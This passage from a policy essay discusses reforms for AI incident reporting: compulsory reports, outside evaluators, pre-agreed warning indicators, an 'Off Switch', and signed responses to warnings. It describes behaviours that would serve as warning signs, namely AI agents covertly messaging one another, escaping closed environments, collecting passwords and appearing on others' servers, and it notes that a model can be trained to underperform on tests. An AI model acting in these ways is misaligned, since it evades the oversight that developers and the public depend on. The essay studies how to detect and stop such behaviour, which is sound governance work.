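The evidence for making reporting compulsory is that voluntary reporting has been slow. Both OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face and its first six published incidents left out things the company already knew. The likely problem with compulsory reporting is too many reports. Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If an office received 20,000 reports a year and spent half a day on each, it would need about 45 analysts to read them all once. If it asked only for serious incidents, companies would decide what was serious, and the responders of 27 June did not think their alert was serious enough to stop a test. One option is to require immediate reports of a few specific acts, such as an agent entering someone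 else's computer without permission, and to collect the rest in bulk so analysts can look for patterns.

Outside evaluation is the closest thing AI has to the organised dissent of Israel's review department. METR and Redwood have shown that they can find weaknesses a company's own staff missed, and OpenAI has promised to let evaluators work inside the company. SB 53 protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger.

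But an evaluator who depends on a company for access may become less willing to annoy it, and the company can narrow the review, as OpenAI did when it limited the Hugging Face review to one week. Newsom's plan recognises part of this problem and aims to make sure that auditors assess risks accurately rather than just put on a show of regulation. Even honest auditors can lose influence if nothing bad happens for several years, as Israel's review department did.

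Agreeing on indicators in advance would prevent some arguments. For AI, signs comparable to the 9/11 hijackers' flying lessons might be agents leaving messages for one another, reaching the internet from a closed environment or collecting passwords. OpenAI plans a list of such signs for its own staff. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the American government has concentrated on models' capabilities, and that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating them but did not publish it.

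Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do badly on the test. But if the threshold is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed it or whether officials have moved it, so the indicator gives the public no warning. Publishing the threshold and keeping the test questions secret would avoid much of this difficulty.

Someone must also decide in advance what to do when the indicator appears. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They expect AI to cause human extinction by default, but argue that even people who disagree should want the ability to stop. They concede that the switch would be difficult to build, and they list a suitable emergency plan for companies and governments among the open questions.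 The likely failure is that officials agree on an indicator while it seems remote, then find reasons to make an exception when it appears. By then, stopping a leading company would cost a great deal of money, and a rival might not stop.

The fifth reform, requiring recipients of warnings to answer them, was missing from Israel's system and has received the least attention in AI. SB 53 includes a small version of this requirement. The largest developers must let safety employees report dangers anonymously, and must update them monthly on the investigation and the company's response. Directors and officers must see these reports at least quarterly. No similar rule requires a government office to answer a warning from a company, or a company to answer an outsider who notices its AI agents on their servers.

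Answering a warning may not be enough. OpenAI's executives answered the two employees who warned them about poor monitoring, but the tests went ahead. A more useful rule would require the person who decides to continue to sign a short statement that a regulator could read. The signer would have to say whether the warning is correct, what would change their mind and when they will look at it again. Lawyers would soon learn to draft noncommittal statements. Even so, an executive who had to write that he was going ahead with the monitors off might decide to switch them on.
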